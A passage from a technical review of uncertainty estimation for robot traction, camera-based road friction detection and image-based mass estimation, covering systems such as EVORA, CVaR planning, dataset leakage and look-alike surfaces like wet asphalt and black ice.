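The formula measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and one bit for a choice between two equally likely ones. Suppose 20 networks are given an image of the wet-looking road and each returns 95% asphalt and 5% ice. Each answer has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and so does their average, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Now suppose that on an unfamiliar surface 19 networks return 100% asphalt and one returns 100% ice. Their average is again 95% asphalt and 5% ice, with an entropy of 0.29 bits, but all of it comes from disagreement because each answer has zero entropy. An alarm that measures only disagreement would go off for the unfamiliar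 surface but not for the wet-looking road, which may be ice.

The problem is worse when each network returns a single number. After ideal training with squared error, all 20 would return 0.575, and an engineer could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy.

A detector for out-of-distribution inputs has the same limitation. It typically measures how densely the training images cluster around the new image in the network's feature space. Wet-looking roads are common in the training data, so the density around a new image of one is high and the detector does not flag it.

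Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated this with Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that mixes ordinary handwritten digits with deliberately ambiguous ones. The feature density of a suitably trained network separated digits from pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen, but did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones. The entropy of the network's predictions did separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it could be high or low on clothing. As the researchers trained on more of the dataset, the density rose while the entropy stayed roughly the same, as one would expect if more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

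An estimator therefore needs both measurements, and the density is reliable only if the network keeps different inputs apart in its feature space. Two older types of network in the study mapped images of clothing among those of digits, so their densities overlapped. Mukhoti and colleagues prevented this with a constraint on training.

Both measurements can still miss the ice if the developer collected all the photographs in summer. Every wet-looking road in the collection would then be asphalt, and the network would return 0.6 with near certainty. A similar-looking icy road in winter would pass the density check, and the classifier's output would show little uncertainty. As with the snowy verges, the developer would need photographs from other conditions, here winter, because the distribution can indicate ice only if the training data contain some ice that looks like a wet road.

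### How EVORA predicts traction

EVORA, the off-road system introduced earlier, addresses this problem for vegetation that looks alike but differs in traction (achieved speed divided by commanded speed). *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments* (2022), a predecessor by the same group, combined traction distributions with a density check for unfamiliar ground.

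Cai and colleagues collected data by driving a wheeled robot through a forest for ten minutes. Software divided the ground into map cells and recorded each cell's height and its terrain type, which an image network assigned from 24 categories. The software also stored a histogram of the measured traction for every cell the robot crossed. A second network learned to predict these histograms from the heights and terrain types of the surrounding cells, with separate predictions for driving forward and for turning.

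The traction network does not receive the photograph, so it cannot distinguish two bushes with visibly different leaves if they share a label and a height. Some of the uncertainty that EVORA treats as aleatoric might therefore disappear with more detailed input. However, Cai and colleagues note that histograms are hard to collect for inputs as varied as colour images, because few patches look the same.

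The network outputs a categorical distribution, a list of probabilities for a fixed set of traction ranges. This distribution can have one peak near full speed and another near zero. Unlike a mixture of bell curves, it does not require the developer to choose the number of peaks in advance and cannot assign probability to impossible values.

EVORA has to reduce its reliance on this prediction where the terrain is unfamiliar. It does so with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over such lists of probabilities. The average list that the planner receives is

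(n₀ × prior + n × learned distribution) ÷ (n₀ + n)

The prior gives every traction range the same probability, and n₀ is the number of ranges. The value n represents the amount of relevant evidence in the training data and is proportional to the terrain's feature density. With 20 ranges, for example, the learned distribution makes up 98% of the result when n is 980 and 20% when n is 5. The flat prior makes up the rest. Familiar vegetation with two possible outcomes has a high n, so both peaks remain in the result.

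Training also has to account for the order of the ranges. Suppose there are three ranges and the true traction is low. Two predictions each give 50% to low, but one gives the other 50% to medium and the second gives it to high. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, scores them equally because it depends only on the probability of the correct range. The squared earth mover's distance reflects how far probability would have to move to match the truth. It sums the squared differences between the predicted and true cumulative probabilities, which gives 0.25 for the first prediction and 0.5 for the second.

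Cai and colleagues average this loss over the Dirichlet distribution, so that the network also learns to assign high evidence to terrain it has trained on. On synthetic terrain, this reduced the prediction error from 0.236 with the plain loss to 0.204. The score for detecting unfamiliar terrain, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.802 to 0.834. The final system combines the new loss with cross-entropy, because training on the earth mover's distance alone does not always converge well.

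### Planning with the worst traction

EVORA's planner uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a set fraction of outcomes, taken from the worst end. Low traction is the bad outcome, so EVORA averages the left tail of the distribution. If half of the similar-looking patches have a traction of 0.1 and half have 0.9, the mean is 0.5, although no patch has that traction. The average of the worst 50% is 0.1. If the fraction is set to 100%, CVaR equals the mean.

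Several times a second, the planner generates up to 1,024 possible sequences of speed and steering commands and simulates each one. In every time step, the simulated robot moves by

traction × commanded speed × length of the step

with the CVaR as the traction of the ground beneath it. The planner uses the results to find commands that should reach the goal quickly, carries out the beginning of the plan and then repeats the process. Terrain with a feature density below a set threshold incurs an additional cost, so the robot avoids unfamiliar ground but may still cross familiar ground with uncertain traction if the shortcut is worth it.

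An existing method applies CVaR to the travel cost instead. It draws many random traction maps, simulates every command sequence on each of them and averages the worst results. This is more general, because it does not assume that low traction always leads to a worse outcome, but it requires more computation. In simulation, it could replan 15 times a second, while planners without sampled maps could replan more than 50 times a second.

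Cai and colleagues first compared the planners on 40 simulated maps of dirt and vegetation, with five random draws of traction for each map. They gave the planners the true traction distributions to test planning separately from estimation. At a tail level of 40%, EVORA's planner did better than a planner that assumed no slip and one from a system called WayFAST that used the mean traction. It did about as well as the method with sampled maps, or better.

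On the hardest maps, where vegetation covered 70% of the central zone, a simple planner had the highest success rate. It assumed no slip but had a large penalty for entering vegetation, so it always went around. EVORA's planner was faster but succeeded less often. Lowering its tail level improved the success rate only up to a point. With very low traction, the simulated robot hardly moved within the planning period, so the planner could not find a way around obstacles and the success rate fell again.

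In the first hardware test, a small remote-controlled car drove two laps of an indoor track, where it could take a shortcut through artificial plants or a detour. Each planner had five trials. With a tail level of 80%, EVORA's planner had the best time and succeeded in all five. The planners that used mean traction or assumed no slip turned too widely, took longer and collided more often. The planner that used sampled maps usually took the detour and sometimes stopped near obstacles.

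To save computing power, the car identified vegetation by its green pixels. The rule worked on this track because the turf and fake trees were green and the hard floor was not, but it would also classify a green mat as vegetation. EVORA's distribution can represent differences among objects that share a label, but it inherits any shortcut used to assign the labels. Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail when changes in light or season make the terrain look too different from the training images.

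The second test used Spot, a four-legged robot, in outdoor vegetation after training on five minutes of data. Over six trips per planner, a tail level of 90% gave the best travel time. The planner that used mean traction kept correcting its heading, and the one that assumed no slip got stuck and needed human help when its vegetation penalty was high. Another six trips went past plants much taller than those in the training data. The robot needed human help on these trips when it ignored the density check, which flags unfamiliar terrain, but not when it avoided the flagged terrain. In a simulated forest, a similar check had raised the success rate by up to 30% but made trips longer.

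These tests support using a distribution rather than a mean when bad traction is common. They provide little evidence about rare hazards, and the hardware tests had only five or six trials per setting. The tail levels that worked best on the real robots were 80% and 90%, so the planner discarded only the best 20% or 10% of outcomes. That would barely change the plan on a road that is icy one time in 20.

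### Later systems

Avoiding all unfamiliar ground can be too cautious, so *PIETRA* (Cai, Queeney and colleagues, 2024) replaces EVORA's flat prior with simple physics, in which traction falls as the slope gets steeper or the vegetation gets taller. In a simulation of rocky terrain, this reduced the prediction error on unfamiliar ground from 3.35 to 2.78 and hardly changed the error on familiar ground (2.72 to 2.68). In 20 hardware runs with each method, PIETRA failed once and EVORA three times. All three EVORA failures occurred because the robot left the arena, which it was more likely to do when it took wide turns around unfamiliar terrain.

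The physics prior does not help when terrain that looks familiar can be in either of two physical states. The evidence for such terrain is high, so the system uses the learned distribution and practically ignores the prior. The prior also has no term for ice or water, so it would give a dry slope and an icy one the same traction.

*Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) uses an ensemble of five networks, each predicting a mean and a variance for traction. The average of the variances measures the aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means measures the epistemic uncertainty. The planner simulates the robot's motion with the mean traction and penalizes the sum of the two uncertainties.

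In the braking example, this sort of planner would still calculate a stopping distance of 35.5 m. The penalty might lead it to choose another road, but if there were no other road, it would approach the ice relying on the wrong stopping distance. Each network also returns a single bell curve, which hides the second peak. In their main navigation test, Lee and colleagues left grass out of the training data to see whether the robot would avoid it. The robot avoided the grass and reached the goal in all three trials. Because grass was an unfamiliar surface, the test does not cover look-alikes.

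*Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap even more clearly. Its system for a four-legged robot uses images to predict five outcomes of a footstep, including how far the foot slips, and estimates the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty of each. The navigation map uses only the epistemic estimate, lowering the score of ground where that uncertainty is high. The researchers use the aleatoric estimate only to evaluate the model. So if a familiar-looking floor is sometimes slippery, the map shows its average score with almost no deduction.

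The discarded information appears to be useful. On the real robot, the model's 80% intervals for foot slip, which include both kinds of uncertainty, contained the measured value 80.2% of the time. The image-based predictions explained only about 41% of the variation in slip, and much of the variation therefore came from measurement noise or from things the model could not infer from the image. Bricarello and colleagues tested navigation in a simulation, where the robot completed all ten trials, but the three surfaces all looked different, so discarding this information could not cause a failure.

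Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *EGT*, predict whole journeys instead of the traction of each patch. Their network generates many paths that a particular vehicle and its controller might drive when trying to follow a planned line. The probability of success is the share of these paths that stay close enough to the line and get far enough along it. A set of paths can represent two outcomes, such as reaching the top of a slope and getting stuck halfway, whereas an average path would show neither.

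In 650 simulated trials on new terrain, the method rejected 2.2% of safe paths and accepted 7.7% of unsafe ones. Methods that check tilt or tipping at each point rejected 11.4% to 39.5% of safe paths. A planner that combined the method's predictions with CVaR costs had a failure rate 24 to 42 percentage points lower than one earlier method and 30 to 44 points lower than another. The network's inputs describe the shape of the terrain and the position of the vehicle, so they are the same for a wet slope and an icy slope of the same shape. Its predicted paths would include a slide only if the training simulations had included slippery slopes of that shape.

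*ProTrav* (2026) accounts for a different uncertainty in planning, the terrain's height. It generates many plausible versions of the terrain from incomplete height measurements, calculates the cost of crossing each one, and adds a margin for the spread. This helps when a robot is unsure of the ground's shape, but the method does not model differences in grip on ground of the same shape.

Most of these later systems focus on unfamiliar terrain or uncertain geometry. EVORA still addresses look-alike surfaces most directly among them, by combining a distribution that has several peaks with a simulation based on the worst part of that distribution.

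### Choosing the tail level

The protection CVaR gives depends on the fraction of outcomes it averages. In the braking example, the worst 10% of roads are half ice and half wet asphalt. Their mean μ is 0.35, which gives a stopping distance of 58 m. This is longer than 35.5 m but much shorter than the 204 m the car needs on ice. The planner uses the friction of ice only when the tail is no larger than the 5% of roads that are icy.

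The table extends the example to other tail levels. The last column shows the highest speed the planner could allow if the car must be able to stop within 35.5 m.

| Worst share averaged | Mean μ | Planned stopping distance from 20 m/s | Speed for a planned stop within 35.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (mean) | 0.575 | 35.5 m | 20.0 m/s |
| 80% | 0.569 | 35.8 m | 19.9 m/s |
| 20% | 0.475 | 43 m | 18.2 m/s |
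| 10% | 0.35 | 58 m | 15.6 m/s |
| 5% | 0.10 | 204 m | 8.3 m/s |

The 80% level that worked best for the small car would add less than half a metre to the planned stopping distance. At 10%, the car would slow by more than a fifth, to 15.6 m/s, but on ice it would still not stop in time and would be travelling at about 13 m/s after 35.5 m.

Applying CVaR to the stopping distance instead of to μ gives a more cautious result at the same level. The average distance on the worst 10% of roads is (204 + 34) ÷ 2 = 119 m, about twice the 58 m calculated from the average μ, again because stopping distance is a convex function of μ. But 119 m is still too short on ice, so a suitable tail level is still needed.

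The shape of the predicted distribution also matters. A single bell curve with the correct mean and variance has an average μ of 0.35 in its lowest 5%. A planner using that curve would calculate a braking distance of 58 m, while the true distribution gives 204 m at the same tail level.

The right tail level also depends on how common ice is where the car drives, which may differ from the training data. If only 1% of the wet-looking roads in training were icy, the worst 5% would have a mean μ of 0.5 and a planned stopping distance of 41 m. The planner would calculate the same 41 m on a freezing morning when half of such roads were icy. A developer can allow for this by setting a very low tail level, but the network then has to estimate the probability of rare outcomes accurately from few examples. Conformal calibration, which adjusts a prediction's safety margin using held-out data, can correct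 some errors in these probabilities, but it too needs data that resemble the conditions of use.

Caution slows the vehicle on every road that looks the same, including the 95% that are not icy. A kilometre takes 50 seconds at 20 m/s and two minutes at 8.3 m/s. Some planners let the vehicle trade speed for risk as it drives. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) multiplies the CVaR risk of each piece of ground by the vehicle's speed, so that a slow crossing is not penalized more just because the vehicle spends more time steps on the risky ground. The planner still weighs risk against progress and does not guarantee that the vehicle can stop.

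When asphalt and ice look the same, a better tail level cannot make the car both fast on asphalt and safe on ice. Some road-friction systems therefore give the controller an interval of possible grip instead of one value. To drive faster safely, the car needs information that distinguishes the two surfaces, such as a temperature reading or a measurement of wheel slip.

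## Estimating road friction from cameras

*Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (Sutter, Sulia and colleagues, 2025) cites US government figures in which 21% of vehicle crashes between 2007 and 2016 were related to weather. Of those, 70% happened on wet pavement and 16% on snow or slush. The figures cover all vehicles, so they do not show how often driver-assistance or automated systems estimated friction incorrectly.

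Anti-lock brakes react only once a wheel has started to slip. Automatic emergency brakes act earlier, but they assume the friction of a dry road to avoid false alarms, as Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) point out in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*. On snow, these brakes would therefore start braking too late. A camera could supply a better friction value because it records the road before the wheels reach it.

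### From the image to the brakes

*Vehicle Road Grip Estimation using a Front-facing Camera and Temperature Readings* (Gelotte, 2023) describes a complete system built for a passenger car. Software crops the driving lane from 5 to 15 metres ahead out of the camera image and warps it into a view from above. A small image network classifies this view as dry asphalt, wet asphalt, gravel, snow or ice. A second network checks the full image for snow. Fixed rules then combine both outputs with the air temperature and a road database to choose one surface.

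Each surface has its own curve of friction against wheel slip, which gives the friction coefficient (μ). From μ the system calculates the braking distance, with the formula used earlier for the icy road, and the highest safe speed in a flat bend of radius R:

v = √(μgR)

A car can take a bend with a radius of 50 m at up to 62 km/h when μ is 0.6, but only 25 km/h when μ is 0.1. Gelotte's system only displayed its results to the driver. In an earlier experiment cited in the thesis, other researchers used the recognised surface to adjust an older car's anti-lock brakes, which shortened its stopping distance by 18%.

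Tests on a proving ground showed two separate sources of error. On the gravel track, the system recognised the surface about 89% of the time, but its predicted braking distances were roughly 30% too short. From 80 km/h, it predicted 42 m, but the car needed 62.5 m to stop. Gelotte suggests that the friction curve for gravel did not fit the loose gravel at the site.

The other error was that the system classified the proving ground's track of watered basalt tiles, which imitates ice, as wet asphalt. In the single run from 85 km/h, the car needed 226 m to stop, whereas the formula gives 47 m with a typical μ of 0.6 for wet asphalt. Tiles were not among the network's five classes, so it could not have classified the track correctly.

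Methods also differ in how they convert surface classes to a friction estimate. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing* (2026) multiplies each class's probability by a nominal friction value and adds the results. For a road that is 95% likely to be wet asphalt and 5% likely to be ice, this gives the same misleading average of 0.575 as before. *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole distribution instead. It uses the same weighted sum as the walking robot's material lookup, but takes the grip distributions from many thousands of measurements on real roads and applies the sum to every pixel.

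A third approach trains the network to estimate a grip value directly, without classes. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (Ojala and Seppänen, 2023) presents SIWNet, a network that also estimates how uncertain each value is. SIWNet describes this uncertainty with a single bell curve, cut off at the ends of the scale, so it cannot represent two separate possibilities, such as wet asphalt or ice.

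### Where the reference values come from

Most of the recent winter studies take their reference values from an optical road sensor. It measures how much water, ice and snow is on the surface, and the manufacturer's software converts the result into a "grip factor" between 0.09 and 0.82. Ojala and Seppänen stress that this is not the friction coefficient, which also depends on the tyre. Maanpää and colleagues put the sensor's expected accuracy at about 0.1, so small differences between networks trained on it mean little.

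Wheel slip comes closer to a measurement of friction. For *Self-Supervised Learning of Camera-based Drivable Surface Friction* (2021), Vosahlik, Cech and colleagues drove a one-fifth-scale radio-controlled car over snow, gravel, asphalt and other surfaces. Software estimated grip from motor torque and wheel speeds, which works only while the car accelerates or brakes. The resulting label is μ multiplied by the wheel load and a tyre constant. Labels on the sample images range from 0.74 to 9.26, so they cannot be compared with a friction coefficient.

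A wetness sensor measures one cause of low grip. For *RoadSaW* (2022), Cordes, Reinders and colleagues wet asphalt, cobblestone and concrete on a test track with sprinklers and recorded the depth of the water film to a thousandth of a millimetre. They quote stopping distances from 50 km/h of 21.37 m on dry asphalt and 33.30 m on wet cobblestone. The ratio of these distances is more useful than the distances themselves, because Gelotte's car stopped from 100 km/h in 43.7 m on slightly damp asphalt, equivalent to only about 11 m from 50 km/h.

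People can also label the images. In *Machine Learning Models for Road Surface and Friction Estimation using Front-Camera Images* (2018), Roychowdhury, Zhao and colleagues had two experts label frames from 48 YouTube videos. Sutter and colleagues had people label 21,653 images from 45 roadside cameras in New York State. When the view was dark or distant, these labellers also consulted nearby weather stations, so some labels contain information that isn't in the image.

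A sensor reading may also come from a different piece of road than the image shows. In the SIWNet data, the sensor measured the road directly below the bumper, about 4.6 m before the start of the stretch of road in the network's input image. That stretch was 11 m long, so its middle was about 10 m from the measured spot. Ojala and Seppänen could not pair each reading with an earlier image because the images were too far apart in time. Cordes and colleagues, like Vosahlik and colleagues, used the vehicle's speed to find the reading taken when the vehicle reached the spot in the image.

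The gap is much larger in *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (Ojala and Alamikkotervo, 2024), which introduces a network called WCamNet. It pairs Finnish roadside cameras with road sensors up to 1.5 km away, although most pairs are close together. Each image gets one friction value for the whole road, even when bare tyre tracks run through snow. If one sensor measures a bare track and another measures the snow beside it, two similar images get very different labels. The network then learns their average, as it does when the road itself is ambiguous.

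### Scores on familiar and new roads

The scores in these studies depend heavily on how the researchers separated test images from training images.

| Study | Images | How the test images were kept apart | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roychowdhury and colleagues | 5,300 frames from 48 videos | Sampled by class; no separation by video described | 97% correct, four surface classes |
| Vosahlik and colleagues | About 4,000 from five locations | By location and time | Correlation of 0.98 |
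| Ojala and Seppänen | 4,330 from 12 days | By location | Average error 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Maanpää and colleagues | About 202,000 from Finnish roads | At least 55 m apart, plus three separate drives | Surface correct 94.9% of the time on the 55 m split |
| Ojala and Alamikkotervo | 48,791 from 58 roadside cameras | By camera station | Average error 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Sutter and colleagues | 21,653 from 45 roadside cameras | By camera site | 81.5% correct, weather-related classes |
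| Cordes and colleagues | About 720,000 patches from a test track | By video sequence, plus new season and vehicle | F1 score 96%, falling to between 29% and 88% |

Roychowdhury and colleagues took 40 to 100 frames from each video, at least a second apart, and treated each as an independent sample. If frames from one video were in both the training and test sets, a network could score well by recognising the video. Their second stage, which rated grip as high, medium or low, was right for 89.5% of 114 images. But 100 of those images showed low-grip roads, so labelling every image "low" would have been right for 88% of them.

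Vosahlik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 from a more careful split, although they do not state whether any of the five locations was entirely new to the network. Correlation is also a lenient measure here. Their sample images have labels either below 2 or above 6.7, and a network could achieve a high correlation just by separating two such groups, without ranking the surfaces within each group correctly.

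SIWNet's training and test images came from different locations but could come from the same day. All the summer data came from a single day, so anything peculiar to that day, such as the light or dirt on the lens, could indicate good grip in both training and testing. Ojala and Seppänen acknowledge the lack of variety in the summer data but do not expect it to affect their conclusions about winter roads.

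Both Finnish-led studies that use the 0-to-1 scale tested ResNet50, an existing network design. Its average error was 0.079 on the SIWNet images and 0.184 on the roadside cameras. New camera stations probably explain part of the difference, and the distant sensors, the wider view and the removal of many easy dry-road images may also contribute. WCamNet reduced the roadside-camera error to 0.150 by adding features from DINOv2, a large image network trained on general photographs.

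Accuracy sometimes drops only slightly on new cameras. Sutter and colleagues describe a Wyoming study in which accuracy was at least 97% in validation and 95.3% on a small set from new cameras. That study had three road classes and no category for poor visibility or blocked lenses. The New York data include bad cameras by design, which makes 81.5% a more realistic figure for a whole state network, but they have no class for ice.

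#### A new vehicle on the same track

RoadSaW allows the clearest comparison because the surfaces and the wetness sensor stayed the same. Cordes and colleagues trained on images taken from a truck in November and kept each video sequence within one part of the data split. With three surfaces, each either dry or wet, their best network had an F1 score of 95.8%. This score accounts for both missed and false detections.

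They then tested it on short sequences recorded under other conditions:

| Test images | F1 score, 6 classes | Average confidence, 6 classes | F1 score, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same truck and season | 95.8% | – | 70.8% |
| Truck, May | 88.3% | 0.76 | 20.9% |
| Car, November, with raindrops and wipers | 28.9% | 0.58 | 15.9% |
| Car, June, with raindrops and wipers | 51.2% | 0.54 | 0.8% |

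The 12-class version distinguishes four levels of wetness. Its score of 0.8% is far below the roughly 8% expected from random guessing on balanced classes, so the network was probably making the same mistakes consistently. The car's camera was less than half as high as the truck's, which changes the reflections on a wet road, but the switch to the car also introduced raindrops and wipers, so it is impossible to tell from these results which change caused the errors. Each extra set also has only eight sequences of 13 to 33 seconds.

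Confidence was lower on the car images, but not low enough to reflect how often the answers were wrong. On familiar images, rejecting answers with a confidence below 0.7 removed 11% of them, and the rest were 98.3% accurate. A threshold set on the truck data is not guaranteed to work in a car.

Distance also limits performance. A simpler network scored 91.6% on road patches 7.5 m ahead and 80.3% at 30 m, the furthest distance in the dataset. Based on stopping distances quoted by Cordes and colleagues, a car travelling at 50 km/h on wet cobblestone would need information about the surface from more than 30 m away.

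#### Grip limits on three new drives

Maanpää and colleagues had 37 hours of driving data from Finland. Their main test images were at least 55 m from any training image, but a car at 80 km/h covers that distance in two and a half seconds, during which the weather, light and roadsides would hardly change. They therefore also tested on three drives from other days and roads.

For each pixel, a method had to predict a lower limit that the measured grip should exceed 95% of the time. The table gives the share of readings that exceeded the limit.

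| Method | Main test set | Snowfall in the dark | Snowy road in daylight | Wet and slushy road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks that each predict one value | 89.9% | 82.2% | 91.6% | 75.4% |
| Network that predicts the limits directly | 93.4% | 84.8% | 93.6% | 72.4% |
| Network that predicts a bell curve | 96.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| Surface type with a grip distribution | 97.3% | 88.8% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

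On the wet and slushy drive, the five-network ensemble set its limit too high for about a quarter of the readings. Its limits came only from disagreement between the networks, which can be small even when all of them are wrong, as in the braking example. Attaching a fixed grip distribution to each surface type was more robust because the network could not make the distribution for slush narrower than the spread of the training measurements.

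This robustness made the estimates less precise. On the main test set, the 90% range was 0.20 wide on average, compared with 0.04 for the ensemble, and the typical error of the mean estimate was 0.088, compared with 0.058. Perfect recognition of the surface would have lowered that error only to 0.087, because grip varies within each type. When the method's limit failed on the wet and slushy drive, it also tended to fail by a larger margin. A car using this method would often drive more slowly than necessary but would be less likely to enter slush with a limit meant for a better surface.

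### Do the networks use the road or its surroundings?

A falling score on new roads is consistent with a shortcut, but it does not identify the cue. Some studies offer more specific evidence.

Roychowdhury and colleagues examined which parts of an image activated the filters in their network. Some filters responded to the road, others to the sky or the surroundings. This shows that the network had information about the sky, but not that its output depended on it. They also built a simpler model that received the colour and texture of the sky as separate inputs. It misclassified a water-covered road when the sky was hidden, which they attribute to the narrow view. Because they chose to give that model sky features, the error does not show that a network would learn to use the sky without them.

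Cropping provides somewhat stronger evidence of spurious correlations. In *Assessment of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Road Surface Classification*, Nolte, Kister and Maurer (2018) first gave their networks whole images, and the networks overfitted severely, reaching 80% accuracy on validation images. Accuracy rose to over 90% when the input was only a section of road. The surroundings had probably encouraged the networks to memorise scenes. However, cropping also made the road fill the network's whole 224 × 224 pixel input, so finer texture may explain part of the gain.

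The dataset made such memorising easy. It combined several public collections to keep the network from learning the features of one camera, but each collection contained only some of the six surfaces. One agricultural collection, for example, contained only dirt and grass, so a network that recognised its fields or camera could rule out asphalt without examining the ground.

Shortcuts can also remain within the road itself. Nolte and colleagues found that, after cropping, the networks could mistake overexposed white areas for snow, and dirt roads with patches of grass for grass. They attribute these errors to colour. The networks also often labelled wet asphalt as plain asphalt, which would make a car overestimate its grip.

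Gelotte found that on one recorded gravel road, the predicted surface changed from gravel to dry asphalt as the car accelerated. The training set had few or no gravel images taken at high speed, and Gelotte attributes the error to motion blur, which smooths out the stones in the image. The error did not recur on the proving ground, so the evidence is limited to one recording.

The networks in RoadSaW receive only patches of road, so sky and snowbanks cannot explain the large drop. Removing the surroundings is not enough to make an estimator work with a new camera. Larger patches slightly improved the score on familiar images, from 89.6% to 92.9%.

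A direct test of whether a neural network relies on the road's surroundings would keep the road the same and change the snowbanks or the sky. Neither Nolte and colleagues nor Roychowdhury and colleagues did this, so the evidence for such reliance is plausible but indirect. It is weaker still for season, which usually changes together with light, weather and the road surface.

Surroundings can also be useful. Gelotte deliberately included roadside snow because human drivers use it too. But the system's rules include a version of the snowy-verge shortcut. They treat snow or ice as unlikely when the scene contains no snow, even though black ice can form between bare verges.

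### Black ice and other sensors

To detect black ice that looks like ordinary asphalt, a car needs a measurement besides the camera image.

Air temperature is the cheapest measurement to add to a camera. Gelotte's rules discard a "snow" answer when the air is too warm for snow, which is physically sound. But the air can be warmer than the road. On the June test day, the air was at 14 °C and the track at 12 °C. With a similar difference near freezing, the road could be icy while the air is above 0 °C. Weather data alone also predict friction poorly. Gelotte cites a student project that found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.26 between friction and temperature, dew point or peak wind speed. However, Sutter and colleagues improved their camera-based classifier by adding weather forecasts to the images.

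Near-infrared light separates water from ice more directly. Ice absorbs strongly at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, and water at 1,450. A sensor that shines both wavelengths on the road and compares the reflections can estimate how much of each is present, even when water and ice look equally dark to an ordinary camera. Training labels from optical sensors can therefore depend on differences that the camera image does not fully show.

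Ojala and Seppänen consider these sensors generally too expensive for consumer cars. According to Cordes and colleagues, existing sensors measure only under or directly in front of the vehicle. At 20 m/s, a car reaches a point 5 m ahead in a quarter of a second, which is enough time to adjust the brakes but not to slow down. Polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, also helps to distinguish road conditions, but the camera systems that use it need two cameras with filters.

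Maanpää and colleagues used a car with a colour camera, three thermal cameras and a laser scanner. For the 2025 study they used only the colour camera, because they had found it accurate enough in earlier work. That finding was about typical accuracy over many hours of driving, so thermal cameras might still help on black ice.

An advantage of vehicle signals is that every car already records them. Hariharan and colleagues used wheel speeds, torques, acceleration and steering to distinguish dry or damp roads from snow or ice during steady driving, when the tyres barely slip. Their data came from an electric car on winter tyres, with about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice. Their two models detected 92% and 89% of the snow and ice samples.

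These figures are probably too high. The first model used four-second windows that started every tenth of a second, so neighbouring windows shared 97.5% of their data, and the researchers split individual windows at random between training and testing. They acknowledge the possible leakage. They also left out wet roads, partly because tyres behave much the same on wet and dry roads at low slip, so the method does not address how to tell water from ice. Its smoothed output lags by about three seconds, or 60 m at 20 m/s, and describes road that the car has already crossed.

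*Beyond Semantic Classes* (Borca-Tasciuc, Sharma and Djeumou, 2026) uses such measurements to improve the next visual estimate. Whenever the car crosses a patch of road, the system stores a friction estimate and its uncertainty with a numerical description of how the patch looked. For a new image, it retrieves the stored estimates and weights them by visual similarity without averaging them. The prediction can therefore keep separate peaks for wet asphalt and ice, as needed in the braking example.

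If few stored patches resemble the new image, the system relies more on a general prior, much as EVORA does on unfamiliar terrain.

In a driving simulator, concrete had two levels of friction, one for dry areas and one for black ice. The estimator kept both levels, while a method with one bell curve per material has to merge them. In a simulated race with slippery and grippy areas, the car also improved over repeated laps. But a car on a circuit returns to the same patches each lap, whereas the first icy patch of the winter on a public road may have no counterpart among the stored measurements. In that case, unless the prior includes ice, the system would predict good grip with high confidence.

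The result also depends on what counts as visually similar. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues adjust the image descriptions to reduce the influence of lighting and viewpoint, but this step groups unlabelled images by appearance without using friction measurements, so it does not favour a faint reflection that indicates ice over a more prominent feature unrelated to ice.

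## Estimating the mass and material of objects from images

A robot has to decide how hard to grip an object before touching it. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhysQuantAgent* that force sensors help only after contact. By then, a weak grip may have dropped the object or a strong one may have damaged it. The force needed depends on the object's mass as well as on friction.

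### From a picture to a mass

Many estimators calculate mass from the usual formula:

mass = density × volume

Methods for estimating mass from images take the object's size from a depth measurement or a 3D reconstruction, because a small object nearby and a large one further away can look the same in an image. They identify the material and use its typical density. Many rely on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text.

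The volume in the formula is that of the material itself, without any empty space inside. For a hollow object, the calculation is therefore closer to

mass ≈ density × surface area × wall thickness

A photograph of a closed object doesn't show this thickness, so the estimator has to assume one. *Gen2Physics* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether each part of an object is solid or hollow and uses the matching formula. The paper criticises NeRF2Physics, an earlier method and a common baseline, for assuming a thickness for solid objects too.

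Suppose two closed plastic cubes look identical. Both are 10 cm wide and made of plastic with a density of 1 g/cm³. One is solid and weighs 1,000 g. The other has walls 2 mm thick, and the second formula gives its mass as 1 × 600 × 0.2 = 120 g. (The exact figure is 115 g, because the formula counts the edges twice.) An estimator can measure the cube to the millimetre and identify the plastic correctly but still get the mass wrong by a factor of almost nine. A better material recogniser or depth camera would not correct this error, because it comes from the assumed thickness. If the robot receives only the final mass, it has no access to that assumption.

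The choice of density can also be a hidden source of error. According to *Learning to Weigh Waste* (2026), errors in identifying materials directly affected one earlier estimator's mass estimates, and its labels, such as "metal" and "plastic", were too coarse to capture differences within each category. Steel, for example, is almost three times as dense as aluminium.

### Four measures of error

Papers on mass estimation usually report four measures, averaged over the test objects. The table applies them to the two cubes.

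| Measure | Definition | Hollow cube judged solid | Solid cube judged hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference error (ADE) | Difference between the estimate and the true mass | 0.885 kg | 0.885 kg |
| Absolute log difference error (ALDE) | Difference between their natural logarithms | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Absolute percentage error (APE) | Difference divided by the true mass | 7.70 | 0.885 |
| Minimum ratio error (MnRE) | The smaller of the two masses divided by the larger | 0.115 | 0.115 |

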